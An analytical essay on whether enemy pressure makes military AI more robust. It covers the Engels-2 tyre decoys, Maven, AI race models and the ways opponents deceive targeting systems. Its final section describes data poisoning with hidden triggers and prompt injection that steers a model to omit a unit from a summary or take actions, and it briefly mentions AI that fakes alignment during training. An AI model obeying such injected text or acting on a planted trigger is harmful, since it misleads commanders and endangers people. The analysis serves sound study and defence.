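# Does Having an Enemy Make Military AI Safer? Adversarial Robustness as a Combat Capability

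## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

Military artificial intelligence is software that armed forces use to recognise targets, guide weapons, sort intelligence and plan operations. Unlike most civilian software, it has determined opponents who gain when it fails and often have the means to make it fail. Some writers are hopeful that this will make the technology safer. They argue that a system an enemy can easily fool is a poor weapon, so armed forces that want to win will want AI that is hard to fool.

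In a well-known example of such fooling from the autumn of 2023, Russian crews laid tyres across the wings and fuselages of bombers at Engels-2, an air base some 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Russia also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac. By then Ukraine had received cruise missiles that form an infrared image near the end of their flight and compare it with a stored library of targets. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said in a public talk that many computer-vision models have difficulty identifying a plane with tyres on its wings (The War Zone, *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*). She did not say how many missiles the tyres misled, so the case is better evidence of what the Russians were attempting than of how well it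 worked.

### Three kinds of military AI

Perception and terminal guidance software, such as that in a missile seeker, recognises an object in sensor data and steers a weapon onto it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the American directive on autonomous weapons, described a newer form to Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. The weapon flies to an area, switches on its seeker and runs an image classifier on one picture after another until it finds, say, a Russian tank. A cheaper form is common in Ukraine. When jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone, the software keeps the drone on course for a target the pilot has already chosen. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, prices one such module at $300 per drone and cites an estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones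 reaching their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, though the strikes remain imprecise.

A decision support system processes information and recommends actions to human commanders. The best known is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live drone or satellite video. An operator selects one, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all on one screen. In 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources, and false data might enter through any of them.

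The newest kind is the language-model agent, a large language model (the type of system behind chatbots) that can use tools and carry out a series of steps with little supervision. Maven already includes a studio for building such agents. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) forecast that armed forces would adopt agents over the next few years for work ranging from maintenance to offensive cyberoperations, and warned that the underlying models can be hacked and manipulated. Hostile input to an agent can be a sentence in a document rather than an object in front of a camera.

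The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. American forces used Maven, one of these systems, to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in 38 days. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes officials who said that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000 in September. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, a Pentagon spokesperson said that classified use grew 89 percent from one month to the next, and that the language models at one point processed about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) in a day. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude had raised it to 5,000.

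All of these measure activity, and they come from people with reason to be proud of it. They do not measure how often the software was wrong or how hard Iran tried to deceive it.

### Brittleness, robustness and accuracy

Brittleness is a system's tendency to fail sharply when conditions differ from those of its training and tests. The standard illustration is a trial with US Marines. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had trained a sensor to detect people walking. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. According to the retelling in Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one carried a stripped fir tree in front of him.

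The Marines were testing adversarial robustness, which is how well a system keeps performing when someone chooses inputs or data to make it fail. Natural robustness is how well it handles changes that nobody designed to defeat it, such as fog or new terrain. Maven's early models had little natural robustness either. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), reports that their success rate fell from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

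Engineers usually express performance against an attacker as a pair of fractions:

- clean accuracy = (test inputs the model gets right when nobody alters them) ÷ (all test inputs)
- robust accuracy = (test inputs the model gets right under every alteration the attacker may make) ÷ (all test inputs)

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 aircraft photographs correctly, but an attacker who may cover up to a tenth of each aircraft can make it mislabel 60 of those 90. The model's clean accuracy is 90 percent and its robust accuracy is 30 percent. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the picture unchanged. A robust accuracy figure is meaningless without stated limits on the attacker, since a model that withstands faint changes to individual pixels may still fail when tyres cover part of the aircraft.

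A safety–capability tradeoff exists when more safety means less performance or slower fielding. A safety–capability complementarity exists when more safety also raises performance. The same system can have both. For example, requiring software to explain its conclusions might help an analyst catch a deception but also rule out the best-performing models.

### The five steps

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

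1. The enemy gains from the AI's failures. A bomber that the seeker misses survives, and a painted one may absorb a missile.
2. The enemy can cause those failures, by changing what a system senses or by corrupting the data it relies on.
3. A system that fails under attack has little combat value, however well it did in tests.
4. Armed forces will therefore pay for robustness, in money, in time or in performance given up elsewhere.
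5. Safety and capability therefore rise together.

Some people accept the argument's opening steps without finding them reassuring. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that opponents "will try to counter our systems". Steckler writes that adversaries will have "every incentive" to distort American data collection, and notes reports that China is training soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms.

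The philosopher David Danks gives the fullest reasoning in an IEEE Spectrum essay on adversarial attacks and military AI. He thinks it "almost certainly unwarranted" to hope that attacks on image recognition will stay rare in defence, because the enemy has the time and ability to prepare them. A civilian developer might hope for this because the attacks take careful preparation. Armed forces also most want to send machines into places too dangerous for soldiers, where the enemy has the most control over what the machines sense.

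Danks proposes keeping people in or on the loop, since a person does not mistake a turtle for a rifle because of some added noise. He does not predict that armed forces will buy robust models. A human check is a substitute for robustness, so a buyer who trusts the check has less reason to pay for a better model. Danks concedes that the check fails where software sifts more surveillance data than people can review. Maven operates close to that condition. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is about one every minute and a half, but many people work in parallel, so the rate alone does not show that nobody reviewed them.

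Moore, the Central Command official, supplies the third step. If retraining a model to cope with tyres takes six months, and the Russians put something else on the wings the next day, then the Americans are "spending inordinate amounts of time on computer vision with very little to gain". But Moore wants quick repair, with users near the front able to label new pictures and have the model retrained on them. This second substitute leaves the model as easy to fool as before until someone notices the new trick.

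Horowitz comes closest to stating that combat value leads to spending. He told Schneider that unreliable or unsafe weapons "by definition don't work well", so commanders whose lives depend on them are "strongly incentivized to get it right". He was speaking of reliability in general, not enemy deception in particular. He also said that the training, procedures and incentives that discipline a soldier in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders, who may trust a system like Maven more than it deserves. On his account, then, the incentive is considerably weaker for a commander's dashboard than for a weapon.

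The Iran war gives some reason to take that limit seriously. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says that commanders are using targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A buyer who counts targets per day will not notice a lack of robustness, because a strike on a decoy raises the count as much as a strike on a bomber.

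In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute accept much of the early argument but predict the opposite result. They point out that engineers first developed safety as a discipline to ensure that critical infrastructure and defence systems performed. They hold that putting general-purpose models into military systems gives adversaries new openings, and that weak safety standards may therefore be "precisely what disadvantages" the United States against China. Yet they expect a race to the bottom, because officials and AI companies use competition with China as a reason to field systems sooner and accept more risk. One of their examples is the Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was set up to work out how to evaluate such models for defence use and ended with the creation of a cell for "rapid user-centric experimentation". If they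 are right, the first three steps of the argument can be true while the fourth is false. Armed forces might not pay for robustness even if it would be wise to do so, and formal models of arms races can predict either outcome.

### Who draws the final conclusion

The idea that safety and military effectiveness belong together is not new. CNA (2019), a research organisation that advises the US Navy, recommended experiments to find ways of promoting both at once. A later article in The Cipher Brief, *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, goes further, calling the choice between safety and performance "a false dichotomy" and holding that high-performing AI is the safest AI. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 comes close to the same view. In the passage that Breaking Defense quotes, the plan names the unpredictability of advanced models as an obstacle to using them in defence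 and proposes a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness.

In *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) give the version that starts from the enemy and follows the argument to its end. Both work at AE Studio, a company that does research on alignment, the effort to make AI pursue what its developers intend. They begin with adversaries who can exploit weaknesses in military AI and end with the claim that "alignment research accelerates AI capabilities". But they also complain that American defence procurement treats alignment "as an afterthought", and they ask the government to fund the research directly and write it into contracts. They are arguing that the fourth step should happen, and their complaint about procurement is evidence that it does not.

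### Robustness and the rest of safety

The fifth step also needs a premise that the first four do not supply. An enemy puts pressure only on the properties it gains by attacking, so steps one to four establish at most that those properties improve. For overall safety to improve, either the enemy must have reason to attack every property that matters, or work on the attacked properties must also improve the others.

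Neither is obvious. Khlaaf and Myers West list robustness as one of several dependability properties, beside reliability and availability, and define safety more broadly, as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in a hazardous way. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them students. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites officials who say an American investigation has found the United States responsible. The reported cause was out-of-date intelligence about a site next to a Revolutionary Guard base. That explanation involves no Iranian deception, whatever part software played, and a seeker that nobody could fool would have hit the same building.

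Misalignment, a system's pursuit of something other than what its developers or users intended, raises the same difficulty. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, treats it as a problem beyond general unreliability, and it can arise without an adversary. Rosenblatt and Berg avoid the difficulty by defining alignment as keeping a system faithful to its mission across new situations, long periods and adversarial pressure. Because this definition covers both resistance to attack and pursuit of the intended goals, progress on the first looks like progress on both.

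Another argument reaches the same conclusion without involving an enemy. Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) compares a misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on the launch pad, and calls safety "a required element of geopolitical power". Any sensible buyer would insist on fixing a defect that visible, but will not pay to remove one that acceptance tests do not reveal. Misalignment may be hard to detect. The same article warns that advanced systems may pretend during training to have accepted their trainers' guidance, then follow their own aims once in use. Goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in new conditions, could stay hidden even without pretence.

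## When does an enemy make robustness worth its cost?

In most formal models of AI races, precautions slow a team down. Much of this work follows Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

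Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the trimming adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at

s = µ / (e × n)

with a ceiling of 1. Two bitter enemies (e = 1, µ = 1) each choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is one half. With five such teams it is 80 percent. If the two enemies are only half as hostile, both choose complete safety. Information makes matters worse for the bitter pair: if each knows the other's capability, the risk rises from one half to two thirds, because a team with a narrow lead must cut precautions to keep it.

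In this model, more enmity never produces more safety, which is the opposite of what the military argument predicts. The result depends on safety being subtracted from a team's score (c − s). If the score were c + s, a team that raised its safety would be more likely to win and more likely to succeed after winning, so every team would choose s = 1 regardless of how many rivals it had or how much it hated them. Between these two cases, the result depends on whether safety adds more to performance than it takes away.

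Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let the size of the tradeoff between performance and safety vary. Their players buy computing power and divide it between the two. A player's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. A number θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, from a large "safety tax" when θ is high to little or none when it is low or negative. They suggest self-driving cars as an example of low or negative θ, since few people would buy a car that was not both capable and safe.

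The best policy depends on θ. When two players are alike, and safety and performance respond equally to spending, cheaper computing power lowers safety if θ is above 1 and raises it if θ is below 1. When θ is high, a moderate subsidy does less harm if it goes to the stronger player, because a secure leader can take precautions that two close rivals would skip. When θ is low, subsidizing the weaker player can be better. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model numerically at many settings, not by proving them.

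The military argument requires safety to improve the chance of winning. Even a negative θ means only that work on performance makes safety easier to achieve. The chance of winning still depends on performance alone, so computing power that a player uses for safety does not help it win.

Models written with states in mind keep the tradeoff and examine what makes it worse. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) considers a dangerous new military technology and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of victory. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology until it catches up, provided the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind is not very capable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*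 (2026), safety research advances at a fixed pace, so firms can become safer only by slowing down. Two equally advanced firms both pause while their technology is not too far ahead of safety research, and both race once it gets too far ahead.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a race of this kind online for money. Each participant ran a company and faced one competitor. In every round, both chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 if the competitor played Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the competitor played Unsafe. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units,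 and a tie split them. The winner then risked losing everything earned in the race. The probability of that loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average rate of Unsafe choices was 64.0 percent when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but they did not. Participants' taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, did not predict how they played either.

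The prize helps explain why so many people took risks even at 90 percent. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10 percent risk of losing it, and so earns about 99 units on average. Small leads decide this race, the condition Emery-Xu and colleagues identify as dangerous.

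The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the competitor's previous move. If the competitor had just played Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe reply roughly doubled. The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. That effect appeared after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for each player's first move. Both findings came from exploratory analyses, after the planned ones had failed. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, but the models are doubtful stand-ins for people. They followed no common policy, and a model could state the rules well but track the race poorly.

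The experiment's rules made Unsafe play faster and better paid, so its results are evidence about how people behave once a tradeoff exists, not about whether robust military AI involves one. The military argument also rests on an enemy's ability to make the other side's technology fail, whereas players in the experiment could outrun a competitor but could not make its technology fail.

### A small model with an attacker

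The following model adds that feature. It is illustrative: the numbers are invented, and only the pattern matters. Let a be a system's clean accuracy, r its robust accuracy, and q the probability that the enemy has tampered with any given input. Then

effective accuracy = (1 − q) × a + q × r

Compare a brittle system, with a = 0.95 and r = 0.20, and a robust one, with a = 0.88 and r = 0.60.

| Share of inputs attacked (q) | Brittle system | Robust system |
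|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 0.875 | 0.852 |
| 0.15 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| 0.30 | 0.725 | 0.796 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The robust system scores 0.07 lower than the brittle one on ordinary inputs (0.88 against 0.95) and 0.40 higher on attacked ones, so it does better overall once q, the share of inputs that are attacked, exceeds 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.40), or about 0.15. A buyer who tests only on ordinary inputs picks the brittle system.

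*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) applied the same formula to published results on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The undefended model did better overall as long as attackers had altered fewer than about 17 percent of the images. That figure treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are in war, because an enemy will work hardest on the things it most wants to protect. If a mistake on an attacked input does three times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary one, the threshold in the illustrative model drops from 15 percent to under 6.

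So far q has been fixed, like the chance of fog, but an enemy can choose it. Suppose an attack is worthwhile to the enemy only if it lowers accuracy by more than 0.40. Attacking the brittle system lowers accuracy by 0.75, so the enemy attacks and accuracy falls to 0.20. Attacking the robust system would lower accuracy by only 0.28, so the enemy doesn't attack and accuracy stays at 0.88. By giving up 0.07 of clean accuracy, the buyer gets 0.68 more accuracy than the brittle system would provide. Of that gain, 0.40 comes from better accuracy under attack (0.60 instead of 0.20), and the other 0.28 comes from deterring the attack (0.88 instead of 0.60).

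The result depends heavily on the cost of attack:

- If an attack costs less than 0.28, the enemy attacks both systems, and the robust one wins by 0.60 to 0.20.
- If it costs between 0.28 and 0.75, the enemy attacks only the brittle one, and the robust one wins by 0.88 to 0.20.
- If it costs more than 0.75, the enemy attacks neither, and the brittle one wins by 0.95 to 0.88.

An opponent who finds attacks difficult therefore gives a buyer no reason to pay for robustness, however hostile that opponent is. Samsinger and colleagues think that attacks will usually cost almost nothing, in which case a rational attacker always attacks and cannot be deterred. The value of robustness then depends on the share of inputs the attacker can reach. They expect that share to be small in practice, often too small to justify the defended model. A battlefield may be different because, as Danks argued, armed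 forces most want to send machines where the enemy has the most control over what the machines sense.

Deterrence also requires the enemy to know which system it faces. If it does not, neither side has a settled best choice. A buyer who expects no attack prefers the brittle system, which gives the enemy a reason to attack. The buyer then switches to the robust system, and the enemy stops attacking. Samsinger and colleagues prove that a closely related game has a single equilibrium, in which both sides act unpredictably. With the numbers above, the buyer fields the brittle system about a quarter of the time, the enemy attacks about 15 percent of the time, and average accuracy is 0.84. When the enemy can see that the system is robust, accuracy is 0.88. Armed forces have reasons to keep the workings of their weapons secret, but in this example hiding which system they field lowers average accuracy.

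If deterrence works, the service records show a system that nobody attacked and that made more mistakes than the cheaper alternative would have on the same inputs. An official looking for savings could easily conclude that the robustness was a waste.

### Delay brings the tradeoff back

In the model so far, both systems are ready on the same day. Suppose instead that the robust system arrives late in a 24-month war, and the enemy needs 12 months to work out how to attack the brittle one. The brittle system then performs at 0.95 for 12 months and at 0.20 for the next 12. To match that total at a steady 0.88, the robust system needs nearly 16 months of service, so it must arrive within about 8 months. If the enemy needs 18 months to find its attack, the robust system must arrive within about 3 months. If the enemy can attack from the first day, the robust system is the better choice even if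 it arrives 18 months late.

An enemy that is slow to adapt therefore favours whoever fields first. Quick repair of the kind Moore wants has the same effect, because each retraining restores the brittle system's high accuracy for a while. An army with enough money could also field the brittle system now and replace it later, but the replacement would have to compete for funds with a system that may still appear to be working well.

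Scharre (2021) writes in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that armed forces have strong institutional reasons to want robust and secure equipment, and often accept extra size or weight to get it, but may also cut testing to field AI before a competitor does. He cites the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, which a programme can face whether or not an enemy is close behind. How armed forces have chosen between speed and robustness when buying AI is a separate, factual question.

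### The conditions for complementarity

In this model, robustness and combat value rise together when five things are true.

1. The enemy can tamper with a large enough share of what the system senses or reads. The share can be small if the robust system gives up little on ordinary inputs and saves a lot on attacked ones.
2. The robust system either keeps working under attack or makes attacks cost more than they gain.
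3. It is ready before the brittle system has built up too large a head start.
4. The buyer can tell the two systems apart before the war, which takes tests against a competent attacker.
5. The safety property in question affects accuracy, with or without an attack.

The fifth condition is the narrowest. Two systems could both have a = 0.88 and r = 0.60, while only one holds fire when it detects people near the target. The formula gives them the same score. If that check lowers clean accuracy by 0.01 or delays fielding by a month, the buyer in the model drops the check. More enemy pressure does not help, because raising q only gives more weight to r, which the check does not change.

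Economists describe a similar problem in civilian markets. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that companies will find it rational to deploy AI agents whose work they cannot afford to verify. Such agents can do well on what people measure while violating intentions that nobody measured. By that reasoning, a military buyer who scores bids on accuracy would get accuracy but learn little about whether a system pursues the intended goal in conditions the tests left out.

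A competitor in a race may also bear only part of the harm it risks. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that share the risk of a catastrophe while competing for a commercial prize. Each company counts only its own share of the danger, so they race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas a common rule that served their joint interest would extend it to 69. Gan takes the 18 months from a published scenario as an assumption, so the gap illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast. An army is in much the same position with a weapon that might start an unwanted war, since the other country and its neighbours would bear much of the damage.

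A government can still make such properties a condition of purchase and reject any system that lacks them, however accurate it is. The pressure to do so has to come from law, commanders or voters, because the enemy does not create it.

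## How do opponents deceive and exploit military AI?

Robustness is worth paying for when an enemy can cheaply change much of what a system senses or reads. The enemy can interfere at several points between an object in the field and a commander's decision. For example, a camera films a vehicle, and software trained on earlier pictures labels it. The label joins other reports in a database, and a language model may summarise them before a commander with limited time decides what to do.

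| Where the opponent interferes | What the opponent needs | What fails | How the failure might come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene (decoys, camouflage) | Control of the object or the ground, and a rough idea of what the sensor looks for | The system misses a real target or reports a false one | Wreckage, or a closer look |
| The sensor signal (spoofing) | A transmitter or reflector, and some knowledge of the sensor | The sensor records something that is not there | Another kind of sensor disagrees |
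| Training data (poisoning, hidden triggers) | A way to get material into the training set, perhaps years ahead | The model learns a wrong rule | An audit of the data, or a failure in battle |
| Live data feeds | A source the other side trusts, or access to its network | Working software reaches a wrong conclusion | Sources contradict each other |
| Text that a language model reads | A document or message the model will process | The model follows the enemy's instructions | Logs of what the model did |
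| Human attention (saturation) | Large numbers of cheap objects or reports | People check less, or run out of ammunition | At once, though the remedy may be slow |

Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute, writing for the Modern War Institute, sort attacks by the stage of a system's life. Poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from, and evasion changes what it senses in use. In reverse engineering, the attacker sends inputs to the system and watches the responses until they have enough information to build a copy. Against target-recognition software, that could mean driving out different vehicles and noting which ones draw a reaction. In an inference attack, the attacker uses similar access to work out what the training data contained, and might learn that the other side has secret pictures of a new weapon. Reverse engineering and inference don't cause wrong decisions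 by themselves, but an attacker with a copy can rehearse an evasion in private.

### Changing the scene

Marines beat a DARPA sensor with somersaults, a cardboard box and a fir tree, using no machine learning. The sensor was part of Squad X, a programme meant to make infantry more aware of their surroundings, including people approaching. For six days before the contest, a squad of Marines had walked around in front of the sensor to supply training data. Phil Root, a DARPA official, described the contest to Paul Scharre, who recounts it in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose retells the story.

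The Marines had supplied the training data, so they could presumably guess that the system had learned to recognise a person walking and little else. Scharre says the result did not reflect what AI could do even in 2023. A model trained on people crawling, crouching and carrying things might well have caught some of the Marines. He also expects that such edge cases will never run out, because people keep adapting.

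Keeping an image classifier secret gave it little protection from attack in a study by the research organisation RAND. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) trained a simple classifier that labelled 73 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly, then altered the pictures to fool it. They cut its accuracy to 8 percent when they had full knowledge of the model, and to 18 percent when they knew nothing about its design or training data and could only practise on a substitute they had built themselves. The second attack worked because an input designed to confuse one model can trigger similar behaviour in another, which researchers call transferability (Alhajjar, 2022, *Adversarial Machine Learning*).

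In that experiment the researchers changed the picture files directly. An enemy usually has to paint, cover or move real objects in the field instead, and attacks with printed patterns have proved harder to carry out there. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects threaten the Pentagon less than the academic literature implies, and that ordinary concealment is often cheaper and more effective.

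Ordinary concealment can also go unnoticed for a long time. Zhang and colleagues studied a scenario in which people review the objects that the software reports, including decoys, but not the launchers it misses. They write that the time needed to notice an attack varies widely, depending on luck, spot checks and statistical alerts. Engineers may then need days or weeks to develop a fix, but only hours to install it. They compare this to radar in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's equipment and the advantage went to the side that noticed this and replaced its equipment faster.

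### Changing the signal

Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals. For example, a drone that accepts a false satellite-navigation signal will miscalculate its position, no matter how well its software recognises targets.

Zhang and colleagues tested a simple form of interference with synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from radar echoes and works at night and through vegetation. They added simulated foot-wide corner reflectors, which bounce radar strongly back towards its source, to vehicles in the images. An AI model's score on a standard measure of finding the vehicles and naming their type fell from 57 to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the model on images with reflectors raised the score to 56 percent. In practice the reflectors might do their owner more harm than good, since an unusually bright spot could prompt someone to send a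 camera for a closer look.

A better-equipped enemy could use transmitters to insert noise or false objects anywhere in the radar image, though it would have to track the sensor very accurately. Such signals could deceive human analysts as well as software, so Zhang and colleagues think it would make no operational sense for this enemy to limit itself to noise that fools only AI. If one trick works on people, conventional sensors and AI models, the enemy has little reason to develop another that works only on the models, and war may therefore not produce AI that resists such specialised attacks.

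An opponent can also withhold the signal a sensor relies on. Ukraine uses acoustic sensors to detect drones. *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, that Russian jet drones may get past some of these sensors by making their final approach in silence. Silence would hide a drone from a trained model about as well as from a human listener.

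### Corrupting what a system learns

Data poisoning requires more patience. Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell imagine an army that suspects the enemy of photographing its armoured vehicles to train a recognition system. The army paints a red star on every vehicle it thinks is under surveillance, so the enemy's model learns to associate red stars with armoured vehicles. When war comes, the army removes the stars. It needs no access to the enemy's computers, only a good guess about which pictures the enemy is collecting. The three compare this to Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army under General Patton to mislead German planners before the Normandy landings.

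An attacker who can change the training set has more options. One is label flipping, or attaching wrong labels to examples, such as marking tanks as lorries. Another is to train the model to respond to a hidden trigger, so that it behaves normally until a particular mark or phrase appears and then makes the error the attacker wants. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the model can still have excellent clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy may also look good if the testers never try the right mark or phrase. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States covertly poison its rivals' data, and warns that the country must expect the same in return.

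It is not publicly known whether anyone has done this to a fielded military system. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) reports that civilian researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab have found hostile content in the training data of widely used AI models, but that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. Hostile material in a training set is evidence that an attack was possible, and perhaps that someone attempted one. Proving that an attack succeeded would also require evidence that the material changed a model's behavior.

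### False reports and hidden instructions

A system with sound training can still reach wrong conclusions from false reports. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Maurin (2026) describes working in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025, where nobody knew which side held a certain trench. He made a fake radio call on a channel the Russians were monitoring, pretending to be in the trench and asking for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, leaving a bunker to check, which revealed that the Russians held the position. The call took almost no effort. It deceived people, but software that turns intercepted calls into a map of enemy positions would have received the same false report.

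*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) turns this kind of opportunity into a military strategy. The paper starts from how widely armed forces and intelligence agencies now use AI to support decisions. The United States uses Maven, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting decision support systems for work ranging from logistics to cyber operations. Even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. All of this analysis depends on large amounts of data, so an opponent can attack it by corrupting the data.

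Bresnick and Probasco also warn of potentially profound consequences for civilian uses of data. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* explains that civilian and military organisations share and reuse the same datasets, so poisoned data meant for a targeting system may end up in civilian infrastructure or in the systems of humanitarian agencies. Unlike sabotaging a tank's fuel, which does limited harm to civilians, corrupting a shared map could affect users the attacker does not know about.

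The argument shows that opponents have a motive and an opportunity, but not that they have succeeded. More data can also help the defender. A system like Central Command's version of Maven, with its 179 sources, has many places for a false report to enter, but also many other reports that might contradict it. Whether the deception works depends on how the software weighs those reports and whether the enemy can corrupt several sources to support the same falsehood.

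An intruder inside the network could alter sensor data directly, without paint or decoys. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) finds that for someone with such access, an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model. Zhang and colleagues add that the same intruder could do more destructive things.

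Language models have a weakness that older software did not. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it works on as one body of text, and it sometimes mistakes one for the other. An enemy can therefore hide an instruction in a document, such as an instruction to leave a certain unit out of a summary. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The enemy needs to know what the model is likely to read, but little else about it. If the model is an agent with access to tools, the hidden instruction may cause it to take an action as well as write a misleading summary.

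False documents can mislead a model even if they contain no instructions. Many systems search a store of documents and have the model answer from what they find. INSS, an Israeli research institute, considers this store part of a system's foundation and notes that poisoned data in it may later distort an assessment or recommendation.

Such failures are harder to catch than a mislabelled tank. *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, points out that an operator can in principle check whether a vehicle is what the classifier reported, and have the model retrained if it was not. Intelligence analysis and operational planning often have no comparable answer to check against. A log might show that an agent sent a file it should not have, but a missing sentence in a summary leaves little trace. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that bad advice from such systems can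 lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human formally remains in control.

### Russia's decoy drones

Saturation gives people and weapons more to deal with than they can handle. The best-documented case is Russia's use of decoy drones against Ukraine, including the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. According to Maurin, both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar strongly, so they look enough like a Shahed attack drone on radar for defenders to treat them as a threat. In Ukrinform's *Enemy now using more decoy drones than Shaheds*, an expert named Kovalenko says the decoys disperse Ukraine's defences, use up ammunition and help Russia locate radars and missile launchers.

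Decoys have made up between a third and a half of Russian drone attacks since early 2025:

- In February 2025 a Ukrainian air force spokesman put the share at 50 percent, as reported by Romanenko (2025), in *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*.
- Over the whole of 2025, Russia launched at least 54,538 drones, of which about 32,200 were strike drones, according to UNITED24 Media's *From Russia with Metal Wings*. That leaves 41 percent for decoys.
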